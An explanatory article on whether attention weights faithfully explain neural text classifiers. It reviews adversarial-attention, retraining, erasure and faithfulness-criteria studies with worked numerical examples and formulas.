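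Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, proposed removing the part of the weights that makes no difference to the output. In the three-word example, both sets of weights reduce to about 0.35, 0.42 and 0.23, and the total is still 1.24. They found that original and adversarial weights reduced to the same values, apart from rounding, and that substituting different reduced weights changed the predictions. They concluded that attention has a causal role.

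This result follows almost directly from the definition, because the removal leaves only the part that affects the output. The reduced weights also mean something different from the weights in the original heatmap. In a classifier with one output score, a word affects the reduced weights only through the score the output layer gives its hidden state. The second word now ranks first because its score is 3, although the network gave it an attention weight of only 0.2.

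### The objection that no network computed the new weights

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter mainly objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the network. Jain and Wallace bypassed the scoring function, which the network had learned together with its other parameters, and searched for new weights separately for each text. They did not show that any single network would produce those weights across a whole dataset.

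Jain and Wallace conceded that the attention mechanism might be unlikely to produce the adversarial weights. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) later applied a similar restriction to transformers, counting alternative weights only if an attention head's comparison of queries and keys can produce them.

Given this objection, the original experiment shows only that the output layer would have given the same answer with other weights once the encoder had produced its hidden states. It does not show whether the network could have learned to use those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also rejected the assumption that an explanation must be the only one possible.

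They designed their own tests around whole trained networks, using LSTM classifiers like Jain and Wallace's. They ran these tests on the diabetes, anaemia, SST and IMDB datasets, after excluding two news datasets on which uniform attention worked almost as well as learned attention.

### Retraining with different random seeds

A network starts training from random parameters, so two training runs can produce different attention weights even when nobody is trying to change them. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight networks that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting parameters, and compared their attention weights with the original network's.

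The weights for SST sentences were surprisingly stable, but those for negative diabetes cases varied widely, so the large divergences Jain and Wallace had found there were less remarkable. Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained networks only to copy the original predictions, without encouraging different attention. Their attention weights diverged from the originals by an average of 0.04 for IMDB, 0.06 for anaemia, 0.08 for SST and 0.10 for diabetes, far below the maximum possible value of 0.69.

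If ordinary training with different seeds produces similar attention weights each time, the result supports Wiegreffe and Pinter. If the weights vary, the result weakens Jain and Wallace's comparison, but it also makes the heatmap a less trustworthy guide to the data, since another seed would have highlighted other words. The test can't show that either heatmap is unfaithful, because two equally accurate networks may really rely on different words.

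Kim, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Limitations of Deep Learning Attention Mechanisms in Clinical Research*, found even less stability with data other than text. They predicted diabetes from a national health survey of 33,065 Koreans, using networks with one attention layer and networks with twenty, and trained ten of each on overlapping portions of the data. The attention weights that the ten networks gave to the survey variables had an average correlation of only 0.01 with one layer and 0.1 with twenty, although both types of network were very accurate. Some of the variation may come from the differences in training data as well as from the random starting values.

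Kim and colleagues raised these correlations to 0.99 and 0.66 by modelling the weights as random draws from a normal distribution. The weights then became small and spread over most variables. Fasting blood glucose, a very strong indicator of diabetes, still did not have one of the six highest weights.

Consistent weights can be unfaithful too. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) tested a detector of fake speech by intervening on the parts of the network that received attention. The attention pattern was stable on both tasks. On one task, attention correlated with the effects of the interventions at 0.62 ($p = 0.03$), but on the other the correlation was −0.28 ($p = 0.35$), which is not distinguishable from zero. On that task, one branch of the network consistently attracted attention even though removing it reduced the detector's errors.

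### Giving the weights to a network without context

Wiegreffe and Pinter next took the attention weights from a trained LSTM classifier and froze them inside a simpler network that processed each word separately. This network could learn how each word related to the label, but it had to average the words using the frozen weights. If the LSTM's weights identify useful words, they should improve the predictions of a network that processes words without context.

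The table gives F1 scores for the positive class. The last row uses weights from the adversarial networks that the next section describes.

| Weights given to the word-level network | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the word-level network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
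| Taken from an adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the LSTM's weights worked better than those the simpler network learned. The gain was large for diabetes but only 0.007 for SST and 0.011 for anaemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter took this as evidence that the weights are not arbitrary and that they measure the importance of words independently of any one model. Adversarial weights did worse than uniform ones on SST and IMDB, so they were poor substitutes for the LSTM's original weights.

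The test measures how useful the weights are for the task, which differs from faithfulness because a word can help another network without having influenced the LSTM's own prediction. The LSTM also computes its weights after processing the whole text, so they may carry some information about its prediction. For example, if the LSTM has already identified a review as negative, it could give more weight to the negative words, which would help the simpler network.

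### Training a whole network to attend elsewhere

The third test addressed the detachment objection. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second LSTM classifier to reproduce the first one's predictions with attention weights as different as possible. The same learned parameters had to work for every text, which ruled out finding alternative weights for each text separately. They varied the balance between the two goals to measure how much further the predictions drifted from the originals as the attention weights became more different.

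The table shows their most accurate adversarial networks among those with an average divergence above 0.4.

| Dataset | F1, original network | F1, adversarial network | Average change in prediction (TVD) | Average divergence of attention (JSD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

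These results support Jain and Wallace, because the alternative weights now come from networks that are about as accurate as the originals. Developers can therefore train a network to show misleading attention weights.

The effect of moving the attention further depended on the data. F1 was still 0.905 on IMDB at a divergence of 0.615, but it fell to 0.690 on the diabetes data at 0.646. According to the slides for *Attention is not not Explanation*, the faster predictions change as attention diverges, the harder the weights are to manipulate and the stronger the case for reading them as an explanation. On most datasets, predictions changed slowly at first, which favoured Jain and Wallace, and on SST they changed little at almost any divergence. Positive diabetes cases were the clearest exception, as they had been in the earlier experiments.

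Jain and Wallace's separate searches still exaggerated how much attention weights can change without affecting the prediction, since they achieved larger divergences with smaller changes in the predictions than the trained adversary did. In one IMDB example containing the phrase "brilliant and moving performances", the separate search put all the weight on a single word, whereas the trained adversary kept weights above 0.1 on several words. In *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020) described alternative weights as real but "not necessarily as prevalent as others have claimed". They also warned against drawing a single conclusion for all tasks and datasets.

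A trained adversary has its own hidden states as well as its own attention weights, which complicates comparing it with the original network. On IMDB, one adversarial LSTM reached an F1 of 0.905 with its unusual weights, but the word-level network reached only 0.700 with the same weights. The LSTM had probably moved useful information into the hidden states of otherwise uninformative words. Its attention could then correctly select useful hidden states while its heatmap highlighted the wrong words. The adversary doesn't prove that the original network's heatmap is wrong.

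### AtteFa, a single score for adversarial training

Amini and Kosseim (2022), in *How (Un)Faithful is Attention?*, turned the adversarial test into a score called AtteFa, short for attention faithfulness. They gave the two goals equal weight, so the score needs only one adversarial training run. It compares the resulting changes in prediction and attention:

$$\text{AtteFa} = \min\left(\frac{\text{TVD}/0.5}{\text{JSD}/0.693},\; 1\right).$$

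Their version of TVD is half the difference in one class probability, so dividing it by 0.5 gives the average change in that probability. The denominator is the attention divergence divided by its maximum. A score near 0 means the second network made nearly the same predictions with different attention. A high score means the predictions changed too, which Amini and Kosseim interpreted as a sign of faithful attention.

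Amini and Kosseim checked the score on artificial sentiment data. Each text had 50 to 100 words, of which a fixed number expressed the correct sentiment and the rest were the word "something". They expected scores to fall as the number of informative words rose, because attention could then shift between them. The table gives averages over nine runs.

| Informative words per text | Word-level network | LSTM |
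|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.030 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.033 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 25 per cent | 0.27 | 0.0006 |
| 50 per cent | 0.20 | 0.0008 |
| 75 per cent | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| 100 per cent | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |

The general trend matches their expectation, but the values around 0.5 have a simpler explanation. With one to ten informative words, every word-level adversary had an F1 score of either 0 or 0.662, the scores a network gets on these data if it gives every text the same label. Such a network's predictions differ from those of an almost perfect classifier by about 0.5 on average, so its AtteFa score is also about 0.5 when the attention divergence is near its maximum. These adversaries changed their attention but no longer reproduced the original predictions, and Amini and Kosseim acknowledged that changing the attention was the easier goal.

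The averages can also hide two very different outcomes. When 25 per cent of the words were informative, four of the nine runs scored below 0.005 and the other five scored between 0.47 and 0.50, so no run scored close to the average of 0.27. Balancing the goals differently might have produced other scores.

The same problem affects the scores on real data. Across the diabetes, anaemia, SST, IMDB and two news datasets, AtteFa ranged from 0.19 to 0.44 for word-level networks and from 0.01 to 0.12 for LSTMs. The word-level adversaries often failed to copy the predictions. On IMDB, their average F1 was 0.16, compared with 0.88 for the original network. AtteFa is therefore more useful for separating clear successes from failures than for ranking datasets with scores in between. Amini and Kosseim tested it only on two-class tasks with a single attention head.

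The LSTM results on the artificial data are easier to interpret because those adversaries remained accurate. They achieved an average F1 of 0.947 even with only one informative word per text, while their attention reached the maximum divergence from the original. To illustrate how this could happen, Amini and Kosseim gave the example of a network that must classify the sentence "football is life" as being about sport or fruit. A word-level network has to attend to "football", but an LSTM can carry that word's information to the hidden state for "is" and attend there instead.

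## Removing the inputs that attention ranks highest

If attention weights measure importance, removing the input with the largest weight should change the prediction more than removing any other. Researchers check this with erasure tests, which remove inputs in order of the network's own attention weights instead of searching for alternative weights. In these tests, inputs with large weights have usually had more influence than random ones, but researchers often reached the influential inputs sooner when they used gradients to rank them. The results also depend on how researchers remove an input and what they count as a faithful explanation.

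### Setting attention weights to zero

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) removed inputs at the attention step and left the text unchanged. Their test had four steps.

1. Run the network and record the probability of each class.
2. Set one or more attention weights to zero.
3. Divide the remaining weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
4. Run the output layer again and compare the new probabilities with the original ones.

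Without the third step, the context vector would shrink towards zero in a way that never happened during training. Serrano and Smith measured the change in class probabilities with the Jensen–Shannon divergence and recorded whether the most probable class changed, which they called a decision flip.

The three-word review from the first section shows what can happen.

| Word removed | Its weight | Remaining weights | Total score | Probability of positive |
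|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 1.24 | 0.78 |
| First | 0.7 | 0.67, 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.79 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.875, 0.125 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.78, 0.22 | 1.60 | 0.83 |

The first word has 70 per cent of the attention, but removing it has the smallest effect, because the effect of removing a word also depends on how far the word's own score (here 1.2) is from the total. Removing any one word does not change the decision.

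This is a lenient test of attention. The hidden states stay the same, so it only checks whether the weights rank them correctly, not whether each one represents the word at its position.

Serrano and Smith tested 24 networks on Yahoo Answers questions from ten topics and on IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews with ten or five possible ratings. Half of the networks were hierarchical, like those of Yang and colleagues, and applied attention first to the words of each sentence and then to the sentences. For these networks, the test removed sentences. The other half applied attention once, to all the words. Each design was used with a recurrent encoder that read the full sequence, with a convolutional encoder that mixed in only close neighbours, and with no encoder.

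### Removing only the top-ranked item

Serrano and Smith first compared the effect of removing the item with the largest attention weight to the effect of removing another item chosen at random. Removing the top item changed the class probabilities more in the vast majority of texts, and in most of the exceptions the two weights were nearly equal. However, the two removals often had almost the same effect even when the weights differed by as much as 0.4.

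Removing the sentence with the highest attention weight rarely changed the decision. In the hierarchical networks with recurrent encoders, it did so for 9 per cent of Yahoo questions, 14 per cent of IMDB reviews, and about 10 per cent of Amazon and Yelp reviews. Removing this sentence still changed more decisions than removing a random one. On Yahoo, 8.7 per cent of decisions changed only when the top sentence was removed, and 1.3 per cent changed only when the random sentence was removed.

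Serrano and Smith found the low totals surprising, because the average text had only 4 to 16 sentences. They suggested that the evidence is often spread across a document. If several sentences each show that a question is about sport, the network can lose any one of them and still predict the right topic. A large weight on one of these sentences may correctly mark it as evidence, even though the prediction doesn't depend on it.

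### How many items had to go

To allow for this redundancy, Serrano and Smith also removed items one after another, from the top of a ranking downwards, until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared four rankings:

- a random order
- the attention weights
- the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each attention weight
- the product of that gradient and the attention weight

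Removing inputs in order of attention often flipped decisions sooner than removing them in random order, but in networks with an encoder it was clearly worse than removing them in order of gradient. In ten of these 16 networks, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking on more than half of the texts. In all 16, the texts where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals outnumbered those where the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1. Ranking by the product of attention and gradient was often slightly better still.

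The gradient and product rankings must have skipped some items with large attention weights, because by the time the decision flipped, they had often removed at least 0.25 less of the total attention than the attention ranking had. Their differences from the attention ranking were therefore not limited to words with tiny weights, which can distort rank correlations.

Attention was the better ranking when only one item was removed. In 14 of the 24 networks, removing attention's top-ranked item flipped more decisions than removing the gradient's. The gradient ranking has an advantage when several items are removed, because gradients can be negative. It places items that favour the current decision first and items that oppose it last, whereas attention weights cannot separate the two.

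All four rankings required many removals to change the label when a recurrent encoder had processed the text. For several combinations of network, dataset and ranking, the median text kept its original label until all or nearly all of its items were removed. In those cases, even a ranking that found the smallest possible set would explain the prediction poorly, because a reader can't take in hundreds of words at once.

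Decisions flipped much sooner with the convolutional encoder, and sooner still with no encoder, where attention did about as well as the gradient or better. This matches Jain and Wallace's finding that attention agrees better with other measures when hidden states contain less context. However, removing inputs in random order also flipped decisions sooner without an encoder, so part of the change came from decisions being easier to overturn.

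### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

A decision flip is a coarse measure, because it ignores any change in probability that leaves the same class on top. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each label, proposed two scores that use the probability itself. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that a model gives to its predicted class $j$ for the text $x$, and let $r$ be the words that an explanation selects. Then

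$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j,$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j.$$

Here $x \setminus r$ is the text without the selected words, and $m(r)_j$ is the probability when the model receives only those words. High comprehensiveness means the model became less confident without the selected words. A low sufficiency score is better because it means those words alone nearly preserve the original confidence.

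When an input contains redundant evidence, a word can be enough for a prediction without being necessary for it. Suppose a model gives the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." a 0.95 probability of being positive. The probability is 0.93 without "great" and 0.94 with only "great". The comprehensiveness of "great" is then 0.02, because removing the word barely changes the probability, and its sufficiency score is 0.01, because the word alone gives nearly the same probability.

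Attention weights do not determine how many words to select, so researchers usually average the scores over several cut-offs. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) used the top 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent on nine datasets, including two of questions about images. The table gives their averages for general attention networks, most of which were LSTMs or convolutional networks with attention added, and for two transformers, which they tested only on the image questions.

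| Ranking | Comprehensiveness, general networks | Sufficiency, general networks | Comprehensiveness, transformers | Sufficiency, transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.060 | 0.226 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Attention weights | 0.248 | 0.105 | 0.136 | 0.150 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.370 | −0.004 | 0.120 | 0.139 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.359 | 0.018 | 0.127 | 0.145 |

In the general networks, ranking inputs by attention works much better than ranking them at random but worse than both methods that use gradients, as in Serrano and Smith's tests. In the transformers, attention and the two gradient methods perform similarly, and all three do much worse than in the general networks.

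### Inputs unlike the training data

Removing words can produce a text unlike anything the model saw in training. If the model's confidence then falls, the missing words may have been important, or the model may have responded badly to a strange input. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, therefore argued that altered inputs should still resemble the training data. It helps to compare removing the top-ranked words with removing random words, since random removal also makes a text strange. However, removing the most informative words may make it stranger.

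One reply is to also remove the words from the training data and train a new model. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted this approach, called ROAR (remove and retrain), from computer vision. They replaced the highest-ranked 10 per cent of words in every text with a mask symbol, trained a new model, and repeated this for larger shares. If a ranking is faithful, performance should fall further than it does when randomly chosen words are masked.

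Redundancy can make a faithful ranking look unfaithful in this test as well. After "great" is masked in the example review, a new model can learn to rely on "liked", which the original ranking may have placed low. Madsen and colleagues therefore recalculated the ranking after each round of masking. On the diabetes data, the gradient-based ranking passed the test only with this change.

They applied the test to eight of Jain and Wallace's datasets, using both RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer, and an LSTM with attention. They evaluated attention weights only in the LSTM, which gives each word a single weight. The most faithful measure varied with the model and the task.

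Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, pointed out that retraining takes a lot of computation, can leak the correct label to the new model, and tests a different model from the one that made the predictions. They instead fine-tuned a single model to handle missing words, leaving half of each batch of texts intact and masking a random share of the words, from none to all, in the other half.

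This did not reduce RoBERTa's average performance on intact texts across 16 datasets. In a statistical test of the model's internal vectors, masked texts consistently resembled its training data, but not after ordinary fine-tuning. With every word masked, the ordinary models did worse than always choosing the most common class, so the objection about unfamiliar inputs is valid.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar masked words in the film-review sentences of SST-2 in the order given by leave-one-out, which reduced performance by an average of 52 percentage points more than random masking. When they ranked words only by the size of the effect, ignoring whether each word had raised or lowered the probability, the difference fell to 17 points. They did not test attention weights, but these also have no sign, so they have the same disadvantage.

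Developers can also build masking into a language model's original training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) did this with Steerling-8B in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. The model learned to reconstruct masked text, so it has a learned representation of a missing word. Tests of classifiers trained without masking still have to use a less natural form of removal.

### Highlighted inputs that count against the prediction

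People usually read a highlighted word as a reason for the prediction. Liu and colleagues proposed the faithfulness violation test to check this reading. The test takes the input $x^*$ whose explanation score $w(x^*)$ is largest in absolute value, removes it, and calculates the change in the probability of the predicted class $\hat y$:

$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat y} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat y}.$$

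A violation occurs when $w(x^*)$ and $\Delta C$ have opposite signs. Attention weights are never negative, so a violation for attention means that removing the input with the highest weight made the model more confident. In the three-word review, for example, removing the first word raises the probability from 0.78 to 0.79.

Liu and colleagues removed inputs in three ways (deleting them, masking them and setting their attention weights to zero) and averaged the results to reduce the effect of any one kind of unfamiliar input. In the general networks, raw attention violated the test in 31 per cent of cases, compared with 43 per cent for random scores and 7 per cent for attention multiplied by its gradient. In the transformers, raw attention was hardly better than random scores, at 45 per cent compared with 47 per cent, while attention multiplied by its gradient violated the test in 29 per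 cent of cases.

Liu and colleagues attributed attention's poor results to its weights not showing whether an input supports or opposes a prediction. In one restaurant review, a customer praised the "good service" but complained of "horrible garbage", and the network predicted a negative rating. The two phrases pushed the prediction in opposite directions, but both could only receive positive attention weights.

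They tested this explanation by adding either the sign or the size of the gradient to the attention weight. The table gives the violation rates for reviews (Yelp), news topics (AG News) and questions about images (VQA 2.0).

| Explanation score | Yelp | AG News | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Attention × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
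| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

Adding the sign helps, but attention multiplied by the size of the gradient, which is never negative, has even fewer violations than the version with the sign. The size of the gradient changes which input comes first, so raw attention must also have been ranking the wrong inputs first.

The test counts a tiny increase in confidence the same as a large one. Some violations may therefore involve inputs that barely affect the prediction, especially in large models whose output changes little when one word or image region is removed. Such violations would still be evidence against attention weights as explanations, because the test removes only the input with the largest weight.

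### The same detector with two kinds of fake speech

An erasure test can give different results for the same trained network. Yugwon Won found this with a fake-speech detector in *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?*. The detector identifies both synthetic voices and replayed recordings of real people. It uses attention to combine 13 layers of a pretrained speech encoder, with hand-designed acoustic measurements as the queries. Won removed each layer in turn from the attention step and recorded how much the detector's error rate rose.

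The correlation of 0.62 in the previous section was for replayed recordings, and the correlation of −0.28, which is not distinguishable from zero, was for synthetic voices. The model's parameters were the same in both cases, so a difference in architecture or training can't explain the contrast.

Won's explanation is that replayed speech carries traces of the loudspeaker, microphone and room, which the encoder tends to ignore but the acoustic measurements capture. Without the part of the network that uses these measurements, the error rate rose from 2.00 to 2.76 per cent for replayed speech but fell from 2.19 to 1.52 per cent for synthetic speech. Attention thus matched influence on the replayed-speech task, where the network performed better with that part.

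The evidence covers only one network and 13 layers, and it concerns layers rather than words. Neighbouring layers contain similar information, so one can compensate for the loss of another. The test may therefore have missed a real relationship for synthetic voices.

### Criteria that rank the same explanations in opposite orders

The tests in this section sometimes favour different explanations. In Liu and colleagues' transformers, multiplying attention by its gradient greatly reduced violations but slightly lowered comprehensiveness, from 0.136 to 0.127. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved that such conflicts can occur even for a single prediction of a simple model.

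Their example has four features, and the model is certain of its prediction when all four are present. Three explanations each select two features. The table rescales their scores to probabilities and adds a third criterion, infidelity, the average squared difference between an explanation's scores and the actual effects of removing each feature alone.

| Explanation | Features selected | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Infidelity (lower is better) |
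|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0 |
| B | 2 and 3 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.064 |
| C | 3 and 4 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.070 |

Each criterion ranks a different explanation first. A gives the exact effect of removing each feature alone, so its infidelity is zero, but it ranks last on the other two criteria. C is the most comprehensive because removing features 3 and 4 together reduces the probability to 0.05. B ranks first on the remaining criterion because features 2 and 3 preserve the most confidence on their own.

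Shanklin and colleagues argued that none of these criteria is the single correct one, because an explanation can be interpreted in more than one way. An attention heatmap could mean that the prediction needed the highlighted words, that those words were enough for it, or that they counted in its favour. Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the violation test check these three claims respectively, so a good score on one does not establish the others.

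They proposed choosing the criterion according to the explanation's purpose, and illustrated this with the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy borrowing add 4 points to an applicant's risk score together, but nothing separately. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values divide the joint effect equally, giving 2 points to each of the combined factors, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. This is a reasonable way to share responsibility for the refusal, but if the record of heavy borrowing is a mistake, correcting it would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either factor in the notice. The applicant would have no reason to check it.

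## Why a large weight can go with a small influence

A word with a large attention weight can have little influence, because the prediction also depends on the hidden state that the weight multiplies. In a classifier with one attention step, the effect of removing a word depends on its weight and on how far the score of its hidden state is from the total score. The hidden state may also contain information about other words, which makes its weight a poor measure of the influence of the word itself. Training methods meant to make attention more faithful have had mixed results.

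### The effect of removing one word

Let $v_i = \theta \cdot h_i$ be the score that the output layer gives hidden state $i$ alone, and let $V = \sum_j a_j v_j$ be the total score. To remove word $i$, Serrano and Smith's test sets its weight to zero and divides the other weights by their sum, $1 - a_i$. The new total is

$$V_{-i} = \frac{V - a_i v_i}{1 - a_i}.$$

Subtracting this from the original total gives the drop in the score:

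$$V - V_{-i} = \frac{a_i (v_i - V)}{1 - a_i}.$$

In the three-word review, the total is 1.24 and the formula gives these results:

| Word | Weight $a_i$ | $a_i/(1 - a_i)$ | Gap $v_i - V$ | Drop in total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 2.33 | −0.04 | −0.09 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.25 | 1.76 | 0.44 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.11 | −3.24 | −0.36 |

A negative drop means that removing the word raises the score. The first word has the least effect because its own score, 1.2, is almost the same as the total.

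The drop also equals $a_i (v_i - V_{-i})$, the word's weight multiplied by the difference between its score and the score the other words would produce without it. The weight therefore limits how much a hidden state can matter at this step, but even a large weight doesn't guarantee any effect. Scores in the example range from −2 to 3, so removing the first word could change the total by at most 0.7 × 5 = 3.5, and removing the third by at most 0.5. The actual changes are 0.09 and 0.36, so the first word has the smaller effect despite its larger weight.

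This explains the redundancy that Serrano and Smith suspected. If every sentence of a question gives the same score for "sport", each gap is zero, so removing any one sentence changes nothing, whatever its weight.

Because $V$ is the weighted average of the scores, the products $a_i (v_i - V)$ always add up to zero. So unless all the scores are equal, removing some words must raise $V$ and removing others must lower it.

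The formula is exact only while the hidden states stay fixed. Deleting a word from the text itself also changes the other hidden states in an LSTM, so leave-one-out can give a different result. The change in probability also depends on the starting score. A drop of 0.44 in the total score lowers the probability from 0.78 to 0.69 in the example, but only from 0.998 to 0.996 if the score starts at 6.

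### Discarding tokens from a language model's memory

Engineers have a practical reason to calculate the same effect in large language models. These models store the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache (key-value cache), which takes up a lot of memory when the text is long. One way to save memory is to discard the tokens that have received the least attention. Goel, Park and colleagues (2025), in *CAOTE*, showed that discarding token $j$ changes a head's output $c$ by

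$$\frac{a_j}{1 - a_j} \lVert v_j - c \rVert,$$

where $v_j$ is now the token's value vector. This is the removal formula with vectors in place of scores and a length in place of a signed difference.

Goel and colleagues added this quantity to three methods that used attention alone to choose which tokens to discard, and tested them on Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models. On LongBench, a collection of 16 long-text tasks, one method improved by more than 30 per cent, and the other two also improved overall. This suggests that choosing by attention alone often discards the wrong tokens.

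Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*, used the same formula but found that it added little to their method. When the cache held only 128 tokens, most of their improvement came from estimating which queries the model would use while writing its answer. Using these estimated queries raised a Mistral model's average LongBench score from 35.87 to 39.81. The gain from including value vectors therefore seems to depend on the rest of the method.

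The effects of removing several tokens do not simply add up. *DropKV* (2026) extends the formula to groups of tokens. In the three-word review, removing the first word raises the score by 0.09 and removing the third raises it by 0.36. Removing both leaves only the second word and raises the score by 1.76, almost four times the sum of the separate effects.

Many small weights can also matter together. According to *MomentKV* (2026), discarding low-attention tokens in LLaMA-3-8B changed the attention output by over 20 per cent on average. The discarded tokens had little total weight, but their average value vector was nearly perpendicular to that of the kept tokens.

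### What gradients and LIME measure in the same network

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, derived formulas for the explanations that attention, gradients and LIME give for one network. The network is a simplified transformer with a single layer, whose heads all use the query of a special classification token. The prediction is the average of the scores that the output layer gives the heads' context vectors. With one head and the notation used above, the formulas become:

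| Explanation | Value for word $i$ |
|---|---|
| Attention | $a_i$ |
| Gradient with respect to the word's embedding | $a_i \left( u + \dfrac{v_i - V}{\sqrt{d}}\, w \right)$ |
| LIME | approximately proportional to $a_i v_i - a'_i v'_i$ |

In the gradient formula, the vector $u$ describes how a change in a word's embedding affects the word's own score, the vector $w$ describes how it affects the word's match with the query, and $d$ is the length of a key. Both vectors are the same for every word. In the LIME formula, $a'_i$ and $v'_i$ are the weight and score of the placeholder that replaces a removed word.

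The gradient is a multiple of the attention weight, and Lopardo and colleagues gave this as a partial explanation for why the two are correlated. The gradient also includes the gap $v_i - V$ from the removal formula, because changing an embedding can shift attention towards or away from the word. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed, so their gradients didn't include this gap.

LIME and the removal formula can rank words differently because LIME replaces a word with a placeholder, whereas the removal formula redistributes the word's weight among the other words. If the placeholder's score is zero, LIME's values for the three-word review are proportional to 0.84, 0.60 and −0.20. LIME then ranks the first word highest, although removing it has the smallest effect. These values are only an illustration, because they come from an approximation that Lopardo and colleagues proved for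 long texts in which every word is different.

The two methods can also disagree about a neutral word, whose score is zero. Lopardo and colleagues considered it an advantage that LIME can give such a word no importance even when its weight is large. But under the removal formula, removing a neutral word with half the total weight doubles the total score, so the word matters a great deal. Each result is correct for the change it describes.

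In one example from a sentiment model, every method gave the word "questionable" a high score, but attention ranked "popular" first. Only LIME and the dot product of the gradient and the embedding showed that "questionable" counted against a positive prediction. Lopardo and colleagues concluded that post-hoc methods can give more useful insights than attention weights. Their formulas show that attention leaves out the output layer, but they don't show which post-hoc method a user should prefer.

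### Hidden states that contain information about other words

The removal formula describes the influence of hidden states, but a heatmap assigns each weight to a word. In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) measured how closely hidden states correspond to single words. They used gradients to calculate each input word's share of the influence on each hidden state. They then calculated the entropy of these shares, scaled so that 0 means one word has all the influence and 1 means all words have equal influence.

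For LSTM classifiers with ordinary attention, the average entropy was 0.71 on IMDB, 0.75 on the hockey and baseball posts and 0.93 on SST. An entropy of 0.93 in a 19-word sentence corresponds to about 15 words having equal influence. Meister and colleagues also found that attention weights correlated much more strongly with the importance of hidden states than with the importance of words.

Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, tested whether attention selects informative hidden states. They grouped the hidden states in the test set by attention rank, with the most attended state from each text in one group, the second most attended in another, and so on. For each group, they estimated the mutual information between the hidden states and the network's output, which measures how much knowing one reveals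 about the other.

With a bidirectional LSTM and additive attention, groups of hidden states that received more attention consistently tended to contain more information about the output, though this order became unreliable when the weights were almost equal. The relationship held even when Wen and colleagues trained networks to use very different attention weights, as Wiegreffe and Pinter had done. This supports the idea that such a network moves information into other hidden states and then attends to those. But these results are averages over a whole test set, so they don't show that attention falls on the right hidden state for any particular prediction.

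Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, tried to make each hidden state represent its own word. They suspected that classifiers lose this connection because nothing in their training rewards them for keeping information about individual words. One of their remedies, called tying, adds a penalty for the distance between each hidden state and the embedding $e_i$ of its word:

$$\frac{\delta}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert h_i - e_i \rVert^2,$$

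where $\delta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Jukić and colleagues later used the same idea in their comparison of post-hoc methods. Another remedy also trains the network to predict randomly masked words from their hidden states. For comparison, Tutek and Šnajder tried simply appending each word's embedding to its hidden state.

They then shuffled the attention weights of the trained networks. The table gives the original F1 score as a percentage, followed in brackets by the number of points lost after shuffling.

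| Dataset | Ordinary LSTM | Embedding appended | Tying | Masked-word prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 (5.0) | 83.7 (4.7) | 83.5 (18.0) | 82.8 (15.6) |
| IMDB | 88.3 (13.4) | 88.3 (14.0) | 87.1 (43.3) | 87.5 (26.5) |
| Business or world news | 95.9 (3.9) | 95.9 (2.6) | 95.0 (14.6) | 95.2 (6.6) |
| Hockey or baseball | 90.9 (14.1) | 91.3 (28.2) | 91.4 (43.2) | 91.5 (66.0) |
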